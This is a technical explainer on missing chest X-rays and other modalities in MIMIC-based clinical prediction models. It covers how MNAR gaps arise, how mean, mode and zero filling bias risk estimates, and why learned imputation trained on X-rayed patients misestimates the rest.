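A dataset usually has gaps from several of these causes. If even a small share of X-rays are missing for an MNAR reason, the dataset as a whole is almost always MNAR, even if all the other gaps have harmless causes.

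### X-rays that exist but are not in the dataset

To build the MIMIC-CXR collection, Johnson and colleagues first identified patients who had a chest X-ray in the hospital's emergency department between 2011 and 2016. They then gathered every chest X-ray those patients had at the hospital during that period. MIMIC's *CXR Record List*, a page of the database's documentation, describes the first step more broadly, as covering everyone admitted to the emergency department. The narrower version is probably right, because Johnson and colleagues' paper describes the search in more detail.

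A patient who came in for planned heart surgery in 2013 and never had an X-ray in the emergency department would therefore have no images in the collection, no matter how many X-rays the surgeons ordered. A model trained on these data would treat that patient the same as one whose doctors saw no need for an X-ray.

The two-step search also means that an X-ray from 2012 is in the collection if the patient had an emergency X-ray at any time up to the end of 2016, even after the stay being studied. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients admitted directly to a ward in 2012, all have a chest X-ray there. Within a month, 100 return through the emergency department and have another X-ray. Of the remaining 900, 270 have an emergency X-ray later, by the end of 2016. The collection would then hold the original X-rays of 370 patients, 27% of whom returned within a month, and no X-rays of the other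 630, none of whom returned in that time.

In this example every patient had an X-ray, so doctors' decisions about whom to X-ray don't explain why some images are missing. An earlier image is in the dataset because the patient returned to hospital. A model could learn that having an X-ray in the dataset predicts readmission, then fail in a working hospital, where all 1,000 images would be available on the day of discharge. This effect follows from how the collection was built, but none of the MIMIC studies discussed here measured how strong it is in practice.

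Researchers can only partly account for the collection's dates. To protect privacy, Johnson and colleagues shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, and MIMIC-IV gives a band of years for each patient instead of the true year. Shifting the dates also removed the day of the week, which would help researchers study why data are absent. In the Boston study of laboratory tests, patients with a normal white cell count on a Sunday survived no more often than patients with an abnormally low count on a Wednesday.

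Study teams also create gaps when they decide which data to include. Liang and colleagues accepted radiology reports from six hours before admission until 24 hours after discharge, but only X-rays taken between admission and discharge. If a patient had an X-ray in the emergency department two hours before formal admission, the report could count as present and the image as absent. Their cohort also runs from 2008 to 2019, twice as long as the period the X-ray collection covers.

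These rules help to explain why 11,431 (89%) of the cohort's 12,793 patients with a radiology report have no X-ray. Some had only another kind of scan, such as a CT. Others must have had a chest X-ray that fell outside the collection or the time window. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that availability reflects both clinical practice and the coverage of the source data, but their counts don't separate the two.

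Care at other hospitals creates the same problem on a larger scale. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, warn that one institution's data may lack important events because patients also receive care elsewhere. A patient transferred with a recent X-ray may not need another, so the new hospital's data would lack an X-ray because one already existed.

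### Readmission by missingness pattern

Liang and colleagues counted outcomes for each missingness pattern among their 20,000 patients. R lists the modalities in the same order as before.

| R | Modalities present | Patients | Readmitted within 30 days | In intensive care within 90 days of discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | Record only | 4,734 | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | Record, radiology report | 2,222 | 8.7% | 2.0% |
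| (1, 0, 1, 0) | Record, discharge summary | 2,468 | 12.7% | 2.6% |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | Record, discharge summary, radiology report | 9,209 | 14.4% | 4.6% |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | Record, X-ray | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | Record, X-ray, radiology report | 69 | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | Record, X-ray, discharge summary | 0 | – | – |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | All four | 1,293 | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| | Whole cohort | 20,000 | 13.7% | 3.4% |

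Patients with all four modalities had the highest readmission rate of any sizeable group, but the rate didn't rise steadily with the number of modalities. Patients with only a structured record were readmitted about as often as the average patient, while those who also had a radiology report were readmitted much less often, at 8.7%. This gap of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 6) is very unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps many of the patients with a report but no discharge summary had a short stay in which a scan ruled out anything serious, though the counts alone can't confirm this.

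Among the five large groups, the rate of later intensive care rises from 1.4% with the record alone to 7.1% with all four modalities. Severity alone, with sicker patients having more data, explains this outcome fairly well but explains readmission badly. A fixed rule such as "a missing modality means lower risk" would therefore be wrong for some patterns and some outcomes.

The five patients with a record and an X-ray but no text all returned within 30 days. At the cohort's average rate, the chance of that is about 1 in 20,000, so it probably wasn't a coincidence. The cause may well lie in the data, since an X-ray normally produces a report and something must have separated the two. The database may have split a single episode of care into two admissions and attached the report to the second. Whatever the cause, a model can't learn a reliable risk for this pattern from five people.

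Even the large differences between groups are of little use for predicting what will happen to individual patients. A model that used only the missingness pattern, assigning each patient the readmission rate of their group, would have an AUROC of about 0.55 in this cohort, barely better than guessing. The same approach would give an AUROC of about 0.64 for later intensive care.

### What the entropy analysis measures

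Zhu and colleagues examined the same question in MIMIC-IV with six modalities: demographics, diagnosis codes, procedure codes, drugs, laboratory values and clinical notes. They found 47 of the 64 possible patterns of present and missing modalities in the data for predicting death within 90 days of discharge, and 54 in the data for predicting readmission within 15 days.

For each pattern they calculated the conditional entropy of the outcome, which measures how uncertain the outcome remains once the pattern is known. If a share $p_r$ of the patients with pattern r die, the entropy in bits is

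$$H(Y \mid R = r) = -p_r \log_2 p_r - (1 - p_r)\log_2(1 - p_r)$$

The measure is 1 when half of the patients die, and 0 when all of them die or all survive. Zhu and colleagues used a normalised version and reported that about 29% of the surviving patients had missingness patterns with a value below 0.2. They took this as evidence that the outcome depends strongly on the pattern.

The figure doesn't establish that much, because low entropy can simply mean that the outcome is rare. They don't say how they normalised the entropy, but if they divided it by its maximum of 1 bit, a value below 0.2 means a death rate under about 3% or over about 97%. If 3% of patients died whatever their pattern, every pattern would have an entropy of about 0.19 and fall in the lowest band, even though knowing the pattern wouldn't help a doctor predict who would die.

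Small groups are also a problem because a pattern that only one patient has always scores zero, as does the group of five in the table above. Counting patients instead of patterns, as Zhu and colleagues did, limits the influence of such groups but doesn't correct for the rarity of the outcome.

A better measure is how far the pattern reduces uncertainty, which is the entropy of the outcome before the pattern is known minus the average entropy afterwards:

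$$I(Y; R) = H(Y) - \sum_r P(R = r)\, H(Y \mid R = r)$$

In Liang and colleagues' cohort, the entropy for readmission falls from 0.578 to 0.573 bits, a reduction of less than 1%. The patterns that Zhu and colleagues studied could be more informative, since they involve other modalities and outcomes, but the 29% figure is not evidence that they are.

Some of their patterns may not involve missing data. A patient without procedure codes may have had no procedures, in which case the empty list is correct and imputing a procedure would introduce an error.

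### Does a link with outcomes show that data are MNAR?

Liang and colleagues describe missing modalities as MNAR when "data availability carries information about patient state and correlates with outcomes". The statistical definition instead concerns the missing values and doesn't include a correlation with outcomes.

The oxygen example from the previous section meets Liang and colleagues' condition but is still MAR, because the doctors based their decisions on oxygen level alone. Suppose that 22% of patients with low oxygen die, as before, and that 4% of patients with normal oxygen die.

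| Oxygen level | X-rayed | Deaths | No X-ray | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 44 (22%) | 50 | 11 (22%) |
| Normal | 75 | 3 (4%) | 675 | 27 (4%) |
| All | 275 | 47 (17%) | 725 | 38 (5%) |

Overall, patients with an X-ray die more than three times as often as patients without one, but within each oxygen group the death rates are the same. Readmission rates by missingness pattern, like those in the MIMIC cohort, correspond to the bottom row of this table, which looks the same whether or not the recorded data account for the difference.

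X-rays can also be MNAR without their absence predicting survival. This would happen if doctors skipped X-rays for patients with an old, healed rib fracture that nobody had recorded, and the fracture had no bearing on survival.

A more informative test is to compare patients with the same recorded data who differ only in their missingness pattern. If their outcome rates still differ, the recorded data don't fully explain the link between missingness and outcome. Unrecorded severity is one possible reason, and it would usually make the data MNAR. But the X-ray may also have changed the outcome, for instance by revealing a pneumonia that doctors then treated. The model of the recorded data may be too crude, so that it matches patients who are not alike. Or the outcome may have affected which images entered the dataset, as it can in MIMIC-CXR.

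If the rates no longer differ, that doesn't prove MAR either, as the rib fractures show. But a model that correctly estimates risk from the observed data will then be calibrated for each pattern of missing data, even if the data are not MAR. For predicted risks, this comparison is therefore more useful than knowing whether the data are MAR, and researchers can make it with the data they have.

Better accuracy from models that use the missingness pattern, such as those of Liang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, can't establish whether the data are MAR or MNAR. The pattern would improve predictions under MNAR, but it could also do so under MAR by standing in for recorded information that the model had used poorly.

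Whether data are MAR or MNAR can be unclear even when researchers remove the data themselves. Zhu and colleagues hid drugs, laboratory values, notes and vital signs at rates that depended on age and on a score for organ failure. They hid laboratory values 30% of the time for young patients with low scores and 8% of the time for old patients with high scores, before scaling to the desired overall rate. They call this MNAR, but it is MAR if the model is given both age and the score. However, the score comes largely from laboratory values and vital signs, so hiding those may also hide the reason the data are missing, which would make the data MNAR.

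Evidence about the missing values has to come from outside the dataset. If X-rays exist but were left out during linkage, researchers with access to the hospital's archive could retrieve a sample and compare it with what a model imputed. That would be far easier than X-raying patients who have no image, but it would provide no evidence about patients whose doctors chose not to X-ray them.

Hospitals could also record why a modality is absent. A chest X-ray report typically has an "indication" section, which gives the reason for the examination. Johnson and colleagues include these reports in the MIMIC notes, so a researcher can often find out why a patient had an X-ray. But an X-ray that a doctor considered and decided against has no such entry.

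## How mean, mode and zero filling distort predictions

Filling missing data with the same value for every patient takes one line of code, needs no second model, and works as easily on a single new patient as on a training set of thousands. How much it distorts predictions depends on why the data are missing and on whether the model trained only on real values or on data that already contained the fill.

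### Filling a category, a number and an embedding

The analyst calculates each fill value once, from the training data, and stores it. In *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data for Clinical Prediction*, Digitale (2025) predicted when children in intensive care could come off a ventilator. Digitale filled gaps in numerical and yes-or-no fields with the training-set mean, and gaps in fields with several categories with the mode (the most frequent category), then used the same values to fill gaps in the test patients' records.

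*Learning with missing values*, a set of lecture slides by Scornet (2025), includes a table of four people. Two are 34 and 18 years old and the other two ages are missing, so mean filling sets both missing ages to 26. The recorded sexes are female, male and female, so mode filling makes the fourth person female. In a yes-or-no field coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, mean filling inserts the share of recorded yeses, such as 0.6, which no real patient can have.

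When a whole modality is missing, the fill takes the place of its latent representation, or embedding. A mean fill sets each of the 256 values in an X-ray embedding to its average over the patients who had an X-ray. The result is not the embedding of an average X-ray and may not resemble that of any real one. A zero fill sets all 256 values to 0.

Zero and the mean are the same fill if the numbers have been through standardisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

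$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

Standardisation turns a value equal to the mean $\bar{x}$ into z = 0. Suppose that 60% of X-rayed patients have a lung opacity, coded as 1 for an opacity and 0 for clear lungs. After standardisation, an opacity is 0.82 and clear lungs are −1.22. Filling missing values with zeros after standardisation therefore assigns patients the 60% average, while doing so before standardisation records them as having no opacity.

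In the model of Liang and colleagues, a separate predictor turns each modality into a few risk scores. The researchers standardise these scores using the patients who have that modality, then set missing scores to zero. A zero for a missing X-ray therefore equals the average score among patients who had an X-ray. The model blocks these zeros before fusion, but a model without that step would treat everyone who lacks an X-ray as a typical X-rayed patient, even though X-rayed patients in this cohort returned to hospital more often than the rest.

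### A model trained on real X-rays, then given a fill

Suppose that, unlike in the earlier oxygen example, the record doesn't show why some patients had no X-ray. A hospital again has 1,000 patients, 200 of them with an opacity. Doctors X-ray 90% of the patients with an opacity and 15% of the others, based on a suspicion that they don't write down, so the data are MNAR. The death rate is 30% among patients with an opacity and 5% among the others, whether or not they have an X-ray. Suppose also, for simplicity, that nothing else in the record helps to predict opacities or deaths.

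| | Patients | With an opacity | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rayed | 300 | 180 (60%) | 60 |
| Not X-rayed | 700 | 20 (2.9%) | 40 |

A team trains a model on the 300 X-rayed patients, with x = 1 for an opacity and x = 0 for clear lungs:

$$\hat p = 0.05 + 0.25x$$

This model is correct for any patient whose lungs the doctors have seen. To use it on the other 700 patients, the team has to fill in a value for x.

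| Fill | x | Predicted risk | Predicted deaths among the 700 (true number: 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 20% | 140 |
| Mode | 1 | 30% | 210 |
| "No opacity" | 0 | 5% | 35 |

Mean filling overstates these patients' risk by 14 percentage points and mode filling by 24. Both methods calculate the fill value from patients whom doctors X-rayed because they looked ill.

Assuming "no opacity" predicts close to the right number of deaths only because these doctors rarely miss an opacity. If they had picked the 300 patients to X-ray at random, 140 of the remaining 700 would have an opacity and 70 would die, twice as many as this fill predicts. Mean filling would then predict exactly 70 deaths, because the X-rayed patients' average would be 0.2, which gives a risk of 10%.

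Mean filling succeeds there only because the model is a straight line. Logistic regression, a very common way to predict risk, uses an S-shaped curve to keep risks between 0 and 1. It would still predict a 30% risk for an opacity and 5% for clear lungs, but at the filled-in value of 0.2 it predicts 7.4%, or 52 deaths instead of 70. Mean filling can therefore bias predictions even when data are missing completely at random.

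Josse, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, give a neat case of this. An input X is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the outcome is X² on average, and a coin toss decides whether X is missing. Squaring the mean of X gives a prediction of 1/4, but the average outcome among patients with a missing X is 1/3. For a smooth risk function f, the gap is roughly

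$$E[f(X)] - f(E[X]) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, f''\, \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

where f'' is the curvature of the function. Here the curvature is 2 and the variance 1/12, which gives 1/12, exactly the difference between 1/3 and 1/4. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, prove bounds of this form for any number of missing inputs. The error is small if the risk is nearly a straight line or if there is little doubt about the missing value. A neural network that takes in an X-ray embedding may well satisfy neither condition.

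### Retraining on the filled data

The natural remedy is to fill the training data in the same way and refit the model, so that it also learns from patients without X-rays. This corrects the total number of predicted deaths but can worsen predictions for patients with complete data.

Mode filling records an opacity for 880 patients, the 180 whose X-rays show one and the 700 who had no X-ray. Deaths number 54 in the first group and 40 in the second, so the model predicts a risk of 94 in 880, or 10.7%, for everyone in both groups. That is too high for the patients without an X-ray, whose true risk is 5.7%, and far too low for the patients with a visible opacity, whose risk is 30%. A ward that reviewed everyone with a predicted risk above 15% would review none of the 180 patients with a visible opacity.

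Random draws preserve the 60:40 split among the X-rayed patients, labelling 420 of the 700 patients without X-rays as having an opacity and 280 as clear, regardless of who is ill. The 180 patients with real opacities are then grouped with 420 people whose risk is 5.7%, so the predicted risk for the whole group is 78 in 600, or 13%. Taking deaths into account when drawing the values gave the right answer in the oxygen example, but here it only raises the figure to 16%, because the X-rayed patients don't represent the rest well.

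Mean filling followed by a straight-line model produces a different error. All 700 filled patients have x = 0.6, the average of the other 300, so they don't change the line's slope, and the estimated effect of an opacity stays correct at 25 percentage points. But the filled patients die less often than a line fitted to the other 300 would predict, so including them lowers the whole line by 10 points. The predicted risk is then 20% for patients whose X-ray shows an opacity, 10% for patients without an X-ray, and an impossible −5% for patients whose X-ray shows clear lungs. Logistic regression avoids the negative risk, but its predictions of about 26%, 7.5% and 0.9% are still wrong for all three groups.

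| Fill and model, after retraining | Opacity on X-ray (true risk: 30%) | Clear X-ray (true risk: 5%) | No X-ray (true risk: 5.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 10.7% | 5% | 10.7% |
| Random draw, ignoring deaths | 13% | 5.5% | 10% on average |
| "No opacity" | 30% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Mean, straight line | 20% | −5% | 10% |
| Mean, flexible model | 30% | 5% | 5.7% |

Every model in the table correctly predicts a total of 100 deaths among the 1,000 patients, so a check of overall calibration would miss errors that appear when X-rayed patients and the others are checked separately. After mode filling, the model predicts 25 deaths among the X-rayed patients, where 60 occur, and 75 among the others, where 40 occur.

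Statisticians call this weakening "attenuation", and it doesn't require MNAR data. Scornet simulated 400 pairs of values with a true correlation of 0.3 and hid 60% of one variable completely at random. In the remaining pairs, that variable had a standard deviation of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.37 with the other. After mean filling, these fell to 0.59 and 0.23. The filled values add data points but no variation, so the variable looks less informative than it is. Digitale lists both effects as drawbacks of mean filling, but also notes the benefit that a constant creates a pattern machine learning can exploit.

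### Why a flexible model can undo the fill

That benefit supports a serious objection to much of the above. The last row of the table comes from the same mean-filled data as the row before it, yet its predictions are all correct. After mean filling, x is 0, 0.6 or 1. A decision tree, which splits patients into groups and gives each group its own risk, can separate these three values and learn risks of 5%, 5.7% and 30%. No actual X-ray gives an x of 0.6, so the number works as a code for "no X-ray", even though it is a terrible estimate of the share of these patients with an opacity.

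MNAR data don't harm such a model either. The doctors' unrecorded suspicion even helps it, because the absence of an X-ray shows that a doctor wasn't worried. The best achievable Brier score in this hospital is 0.081, compared with 0.087 if the doctors had chosen 300 patients by lottery. *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, 2021) gives an extreme case in which the outcome equals a yes-or-no input that is missing whenever the answer is yes. A missing value therefore means yes, and prediction is perfect. The paper also constructs a case where MAR data allow better predictions than MNAR data, so neither kind always has the advantage.

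Several theorems extend this reasoning beyond one yes-or-no input. They concern $E[Y \mid X_{obs}, R]$, the risk given the observed values and the missingness pattern. No prediction made from the available data can have a lower average squared error. A model that reaches this target also has zero bias b(r) for every missingness pattern. The theorems assume a universally consistent learner, a method whose predictions get arbitrarily close to the best possible ones with enough data, whatever the data's distribution. Josse and colleagues mention nearest neighbours, kernel methods and decision trees as examples.

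Josse and colleagues prove that such a learner reaches the target after the crudest fill of all, a single constant. Le Morvan and colleagues then showed that almost any fill will do, whatever caused the gaps. Bertsimas and colleagues worked out exactly what goes wrong when the fill matches a real value. Their conditions differ:

| | Josse and colleagues | Le Morvan and colleagues | Bertsimas and colleagues |
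|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | One constant per input | Almost any smooth function of the observed values | Any fixed function of the observed values |
| Cause of absence | MAR, depending only on inputs that are never missing | Any | Any |
| Inputs that can be missing | One, or several under a stricter form of MAR | Any number | One |
| Kind of input | Continuous | Continuous | Any, if the fill never equals a real value |
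| Outcome | A continuous function of the inputs, plus noise unrelated to the inputs or to absence | A function of the inputs, plus noise that averages zero for every set of observed values and every pattern | No such restriction |

All three results also assume that training data are unlimited and that missing values are filled the same way in training and in use. The results are about predicting a number, but Josse and colleagues and Le Morvan and colleagues explain how they extend to yes-or-no outcomes such as death.

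The condition on noise can fail in clinical practice. If a missed X-ray leaves a pneumonia untreated and the patient dies of it, the absence of the X-ray affects the outcome in a way that the state of the lungs at the time doesn't capture. This is probably not a serious problem, because the theorem of Bertsimas and colleagues doesn't need the condition, and a model that learns the death rate among patients without X-rays will include the effect of missed treatment in that rate.

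The proof by Le Morvan and colleagues is geometric. With three continuous inputs, patients with complete data are scattered through a three-dimensional space. After filling, patients who lack one input all lie on a surface, those who lack two lie on a curve, and those who lack all three lie at a single point. Two different surfaces normally meet only along a curve, where practically no patients lie. A patient's position therefore identifies which values were missing, so the learner can fit the right risk to each surface.

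"Almost any" fill leaves out the exceptions that happen to hide which value was missing. For example, an analyst might replace a missing morning temperature with the evening one, and vice versa. Both groups of patients then have two identical temperatures, and no learner can identify which reading was real. Filling each gap with that variable's mean avoids this problem.

These results reverse the usual advice to impute plausible values. That advice suits estimating coefficients, but for prediction with a flexible model, Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that imputed values should be "as conspicuous as possible". Kamalov (2026) writes in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* that the result of Josse and colleagues explains why mean filling remains widespread.

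### Fills that match real values

The opacity example has a yes-or-no input, so strictly the theorems for continuous inputs don't apply to it. Whether a fill works depends on whether real patients have the same value. With μ for the fill, the formula of Bertsimas and colleagues becomes, in this example,

$$\hat p(\mu) = \alpha\, P(Y = 1 \mid \text{no X-ray}) + (1 - \alpha)\, P(Y = 1 \mid \text{X-ray shows } \mu)$$

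where α is the share of patients with the value μ who got it from the fill. With mode filling, α is 700 out of 880, or 0.795. The model then predicts 0.795 × 5.7% + 0.205 × 30%, which is the 10.7% found above. More data can't improve this, because the filled data no longer contain the information that separates the two groups. With mean filling α is 1, and the model predicts 5.7%.

For categorical variables, both Josse and colleagues and Bertsimas and colleagues recommend treating "missing" as its own category. Across 41 datasets, Bertsimas and colleagues found that mode filling lowered average accuracy by 0.03 to 0.06 when they generated the outcomes artificially, but had no detectable effect on accuracy when the outcomes were real. They suggest that small samples and less flexible models may explain the difference.

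Random draws fall outside the theorems for the same reason, since they are meant to be indistinguishable from real values and so always match some. The model can no longer identify the patients without X-rays, and the predicted risk for a real opacity settles at 13% no matter how many patients the model trains on. Random draws preserve the spread of the data, which is why statisticians prefer them to constant fills, but this is a disadvantage for a flexible predictor that receives only the filled values.

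### Limited data and rigid models

A code is only useful if the model can learn it from the patients available. Suppose the X-ray gives a severity score from 0 to 1 instead of a yes or no, and risk rises steadily with the score. Patients who score 0.59 or 0.61 have a risk of about 20%, but the risk drops to 5.7% at exactly 0.6, the average score assigned to patients without X-rays. A decision tree can isolate that value with two splits. A neural network's predictions change gradually as its inputs change, so it will tend to smooth out the drop, predicting too high a risk for patients without X-rays and too low a risk for patients whose measured scores are near the average.

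Le Morvan and colleagues ran simulations with 50 inputs and half of the values hidden. When the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself (MNAR), a neural network trained on mean-filled data did markedly better if it also received missingness indicators. This suggests that, even with 100,000 training examples, the network had not fully learned to tell from the fills which values were missing, although in principle it could have.

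*Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) compared combinations of imputation methods and models on 19 datasets. More accurate imputation made only a small difference to predictions of real outcomes when the model was powerful, which supports the practical side of the objection. But missingness indicators improved predictions even under MCAR, where absence carries no information about the patient. The indicators presumably help by showing the model which values are less reliable.

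The number of missingness patterns also matters. If d inputs can each be missing, there are up to $2^d$ patterns, which is 131,072 for the 17 structured variables in MedFuse. Whole modalities are easier because four of them allow at most 16 patterns. An all-zero embedding should also be easy to recognise, since a real X-ray is very unlikely to produce one. Rare patterns are still a problem, however. For example, five patients in the cohort of Liang and colleagues had an X-ray but no text.

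Rigid models may never learn the right risks, however much data they have. The straight line in the opacity example would give the same wrong answers with a million patients. Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues show in *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* that even when the outcome is a linear function of the complete data, the best predictor from incomplete data is usually not linear.

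The straight line would be correct if the fill were 0.029, the true share of opacities among the 700 patients without an X-ray, because 5% plus 0.029 × 25% is 5.7%. That number can't be estimated from the X-rays alone, but it can be estimated from the deaths if the fill and the model are fitted together. Bertsimas and colleagues propose this approach and test it on simulated data in which the highest values of an input are missing. With a linear model, mean filling stayed below the best possible accuracy however large the sample grew. A more flexible model narrowed the gap but needed many more observations, whereas fitting the fill and the model together worked with few.

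### A different fill, or different reasons for absence

The fill value has to stay the same after training. Josse and colleagues warn against taking a new mean from the test data, a mistake that is easy to make when a model moves to another hospital. If 40% of the X-rayed patients there have an opacity, software that recalculates the mean will enter 0.4 for everyone without an X-ray, but the model was trained with 0.6 for missing X-rays. A decision tree might group these patients with those who had clear X-rays or with the training patients who had no X-ray, depending on where it splits.

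A model trained only on complete records has not learned to treat a filled-in value as a code for missing data, so the theorems do not justify the earlier predictions of 140 or 210 deaths. Josse and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper that their setting assumes similar missingness patterns in training and use.

The reasons for absence also have to stay the same. The flexible model's 5.7% is the death rate among patients whom doctors decided not to X-ray. If the X-ray machine broke down and none of the 1,000 patients could be X-rayed, the model would predict 57 deaths, but 100 patients would die.

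## How learned and latent-space imputation goes wrong

Unlike a fixed fill, learned imputation estimates a missing X-ray from the rest of the patient's data, so someone with a fever and low oxygen can get a different estimate from someone with a broken wrist. But most of these methods learn to do this from patients who had X-rays. If those patients differ from the others in ways the record doesn't show, the estimates will be wrong.

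### From autoencoders to diffusion models

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. A cross-modal autoencoder rebuilds a different modality, such as an X-ray from a structured record. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) lists a 2017 method that chained several autoencoders. In *SMIL*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe the usual way to train such a network, which is to take samples that have every modality, pretend that one is missing, and train the network to reconstruct it.

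A multimodal variational autoencoder (VAE) describes each patient by a probability distribution over latent representations z instead of a single one. In a 2018 version by Wu and Goodman, each available modality contributes one distribution and the model multiplies them together, so a missing modality simply drops out of the product. A draw from the result, passed through a decoder, gives the missing modality. Training maximises

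$$E_{q}[\log p(x_{obs} \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x_{obs})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term of the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction of the observed data, and the second penalises latent distributions that are far from a standard normal distribution. *Robust Multimodal Survival Prediction with the Latent Differentiation Conditional Variational AutoEncoder*, a 2025 successor, estimates missing genetic data from images of tissue slides.

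Ma and colleagues designed SMIL for datasets in which up to 90% of training samples lack a modality. It condenses the complete samples' features into a set of typical profiles, M, and adds these together with random weights:

$$\hat x_2 = \langle \omega, M \rangle, \qquad \omega \sim \mathcal{N}(I, \sigma), \qquad \sigma = f(x_1)$$

SMIL fixes the means of the weights, so the available modality, $x_1$, determines only how widely they vary. According to these equations, the average reconstruction is the same for everyone, which makes SMIL closer to a fixed fill with added noise than to an individual estimate. Ma and colleagues tested it on film posters, video clips and spoken digits, not on patients.

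Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *M3Care*, borrow from similar patients instead. Their model encodes each available modality, then compares every pair of patients in a batch, one modality at a time. The comparison builds on a kernel, which is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they diverge:

$$k(h_i, h_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A small network adapts this measure to the task, so that two patients can count as similar for one diagnosis and not for another. With $\Pi^m_{ij}$ for the adapted similarity in modality m, the model averages over the modalities that both patients have:

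$$S_{ij} = \frac{\sum_m \text{mask}^m_{ij}\, \Pi^m_{ij}}{\sum_m \text{mask}^m_{ij}}$$

The mask is 1 if both patients have modality m and 0 otherwise. Similarities below a learned threshold become zero. A graph network then mixes the patients' representations in two rounds:

$$\hat H^m = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(S\,\mathrm{ReLU}(S H^m W_0)\,W_1\big)$$

Here $H^m$ has one row per patient, $W_0$ and $W_1$ are learned weights, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A patient who lacks modality $m$ receives their row of $\hat H^m$ as a substitute. Patients who have the modality get a blend of their own representation and their neighbours'.

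Later methods put more emphasis on uncertainty. *Amplifying Prominent Representations in Multimodal Learning via Variational Dirichlet Process* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPMM, which fits a mixture of bell curves to each modality's latent representations and draws any missing representation at random from that mixture. *Characterizing the Predictive Impact of Modalities with Supervised Latent-Variable Modeling* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2026) introduces PRIMO, which replaces the VAE's reconstruction term, $\log p(x_{obs} \mid z)$, with $\log p(y \mid x_{obs}, z)$, so z only has to capture whatever in the missing modality affects the outcome y. PRIMO then draws many values of z for each patient and averages the predictions.

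During training, a diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to a real latent representation, using the noisy version and the patient's other data. To impute a missing representation, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. The result differs from run to run, and a decoder can turn it into an image. *MUST* (2026) uses diffusion to predict cancer survival when either tissue slides or genetic data are missing.

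| Method | Input when a modality is missing | What training minimises | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-modal autoencoder | The patient's other modalities | Typically squared distance from the real modality or its latent representation | One estimate |
| Multimodal VAE | The patient's other modalities | Reconstruction error plus the penalty on latent distributions | A random draw |
| SMIL | The available modality and the stored profiles | Prediction error on complete samples, after a training step on incomplete ones | A random mix of profiles |
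| M3Care | The patient's other modalities and the rest of the batch | Prediction error plus a penalty that keeps the similarity measure stable | A mix of similar patients' representations |
| DPMM | The fitted mixture only | Prediction error plus penalties on the mixture | A random draw |
| PRIMO | The patient's other modality | Prediction error plus penalties on latent distributions | An average of many predictions |
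| Latent diffusion | Random noise and the patient's other data | Squared error in the predicted noise | A random draw, as a latent representation or an image |
| Report generator | An X-ray, sometimes with earlier ones | Error in predicting each next word | A written report |

### Learning from patients who had an X-ray

Write R = 1 for patients who have an X-ray and R = 0 for those who don't. Let x be the rest of the patient's data and z the latent representation that an X-ray would give. A network $\hat z(x)$ trained with squared error minimises

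$$E\big[\|z - \hat z(x)\|^2 \mid R = 1\big]$$

The condition R = 1 is unavoidable because calculating the error requires a real X-ray. Among X-rayed patients with the same x, let $\mu_1(x) = E[z \mid x, R = 1]$ be the average latent representation. The expected error of any estimate a then splits in two:

$$E\big[\|z - a\|^2 \mid x, R = 1\big] = E\big[\|z - \mu_1(x)\|^2 \mid x, R = 1\big] + \|a - \mu_1(x)\|^2$$

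Only the last term depends on a, and it is zero when a equals $\mu_1(x)$. With enough data, a flexible network therefore learns the average for X-rayed patients. Imputation needs $\mu_0(x) = E[z \mid x, R = 0]$, the average for the others. Under MAR the two are equal, because patients with the same observed data have the same distribution of missing values. Otherwise the imputed value has a bias of

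$$\mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z, R \mid x)}{P(R = 1 \mid x)\,P(R = 0 \mid x)}$$

The covariance measures how closely the presence of an X-ray tracks what it would show, among patients whose other data are identical.

Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and a single latent number, z, describes their lungs. It is 0 for the 50 patients with clear lungs and 2 for the 50 with severe disease. Acting on signs that nobody wrote down, doctors X-ray 40 of the patients with severe disease and 10 of those with clear lungs. The average z is 1.6 among the X-rayed patients and 0.4 among the rest. A network trained perfectly on the X-rayed patients fills in 1.6 for everyone else, and more training data only brings an imperfect network closer to 1.6. Hiding some of the real X-rays as a test wouldn't reveal the problem, because 1.6 is the right average for the patients who had them.

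Methods that draw imputed values from a distribution have the same problem. A diffusion model trained on real X-rays learns the distribution of z among patients with R = 1, so in this example it would impute severe disease for 80% of the patients without X-rays, when only 20% have it. A multimodal VAE can train on patients with incomplete data, and under MAR its likelihood has the "ignorable" property described earlier, but its X-ray decoder still learns only from real X-rays.

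Few of these papers discuss the MAR assumption. Zhu and colleagues, whose review covers cross-modal autoencoders, SMIL and M3Care, write that existing methods generally assume MAR. Chan and colleagues are unusual in stating the assumption outright, but their method draws a missing representation from the modality's overall distribution, without using the patient's own record. Like filling in the average of all X-rayed patients, this requires a stronger assumption than MAR, closer to MCAR. In their MIMIC-IV data, only 5,931 of 25,071 intensive-care stays had a matching X-ray.

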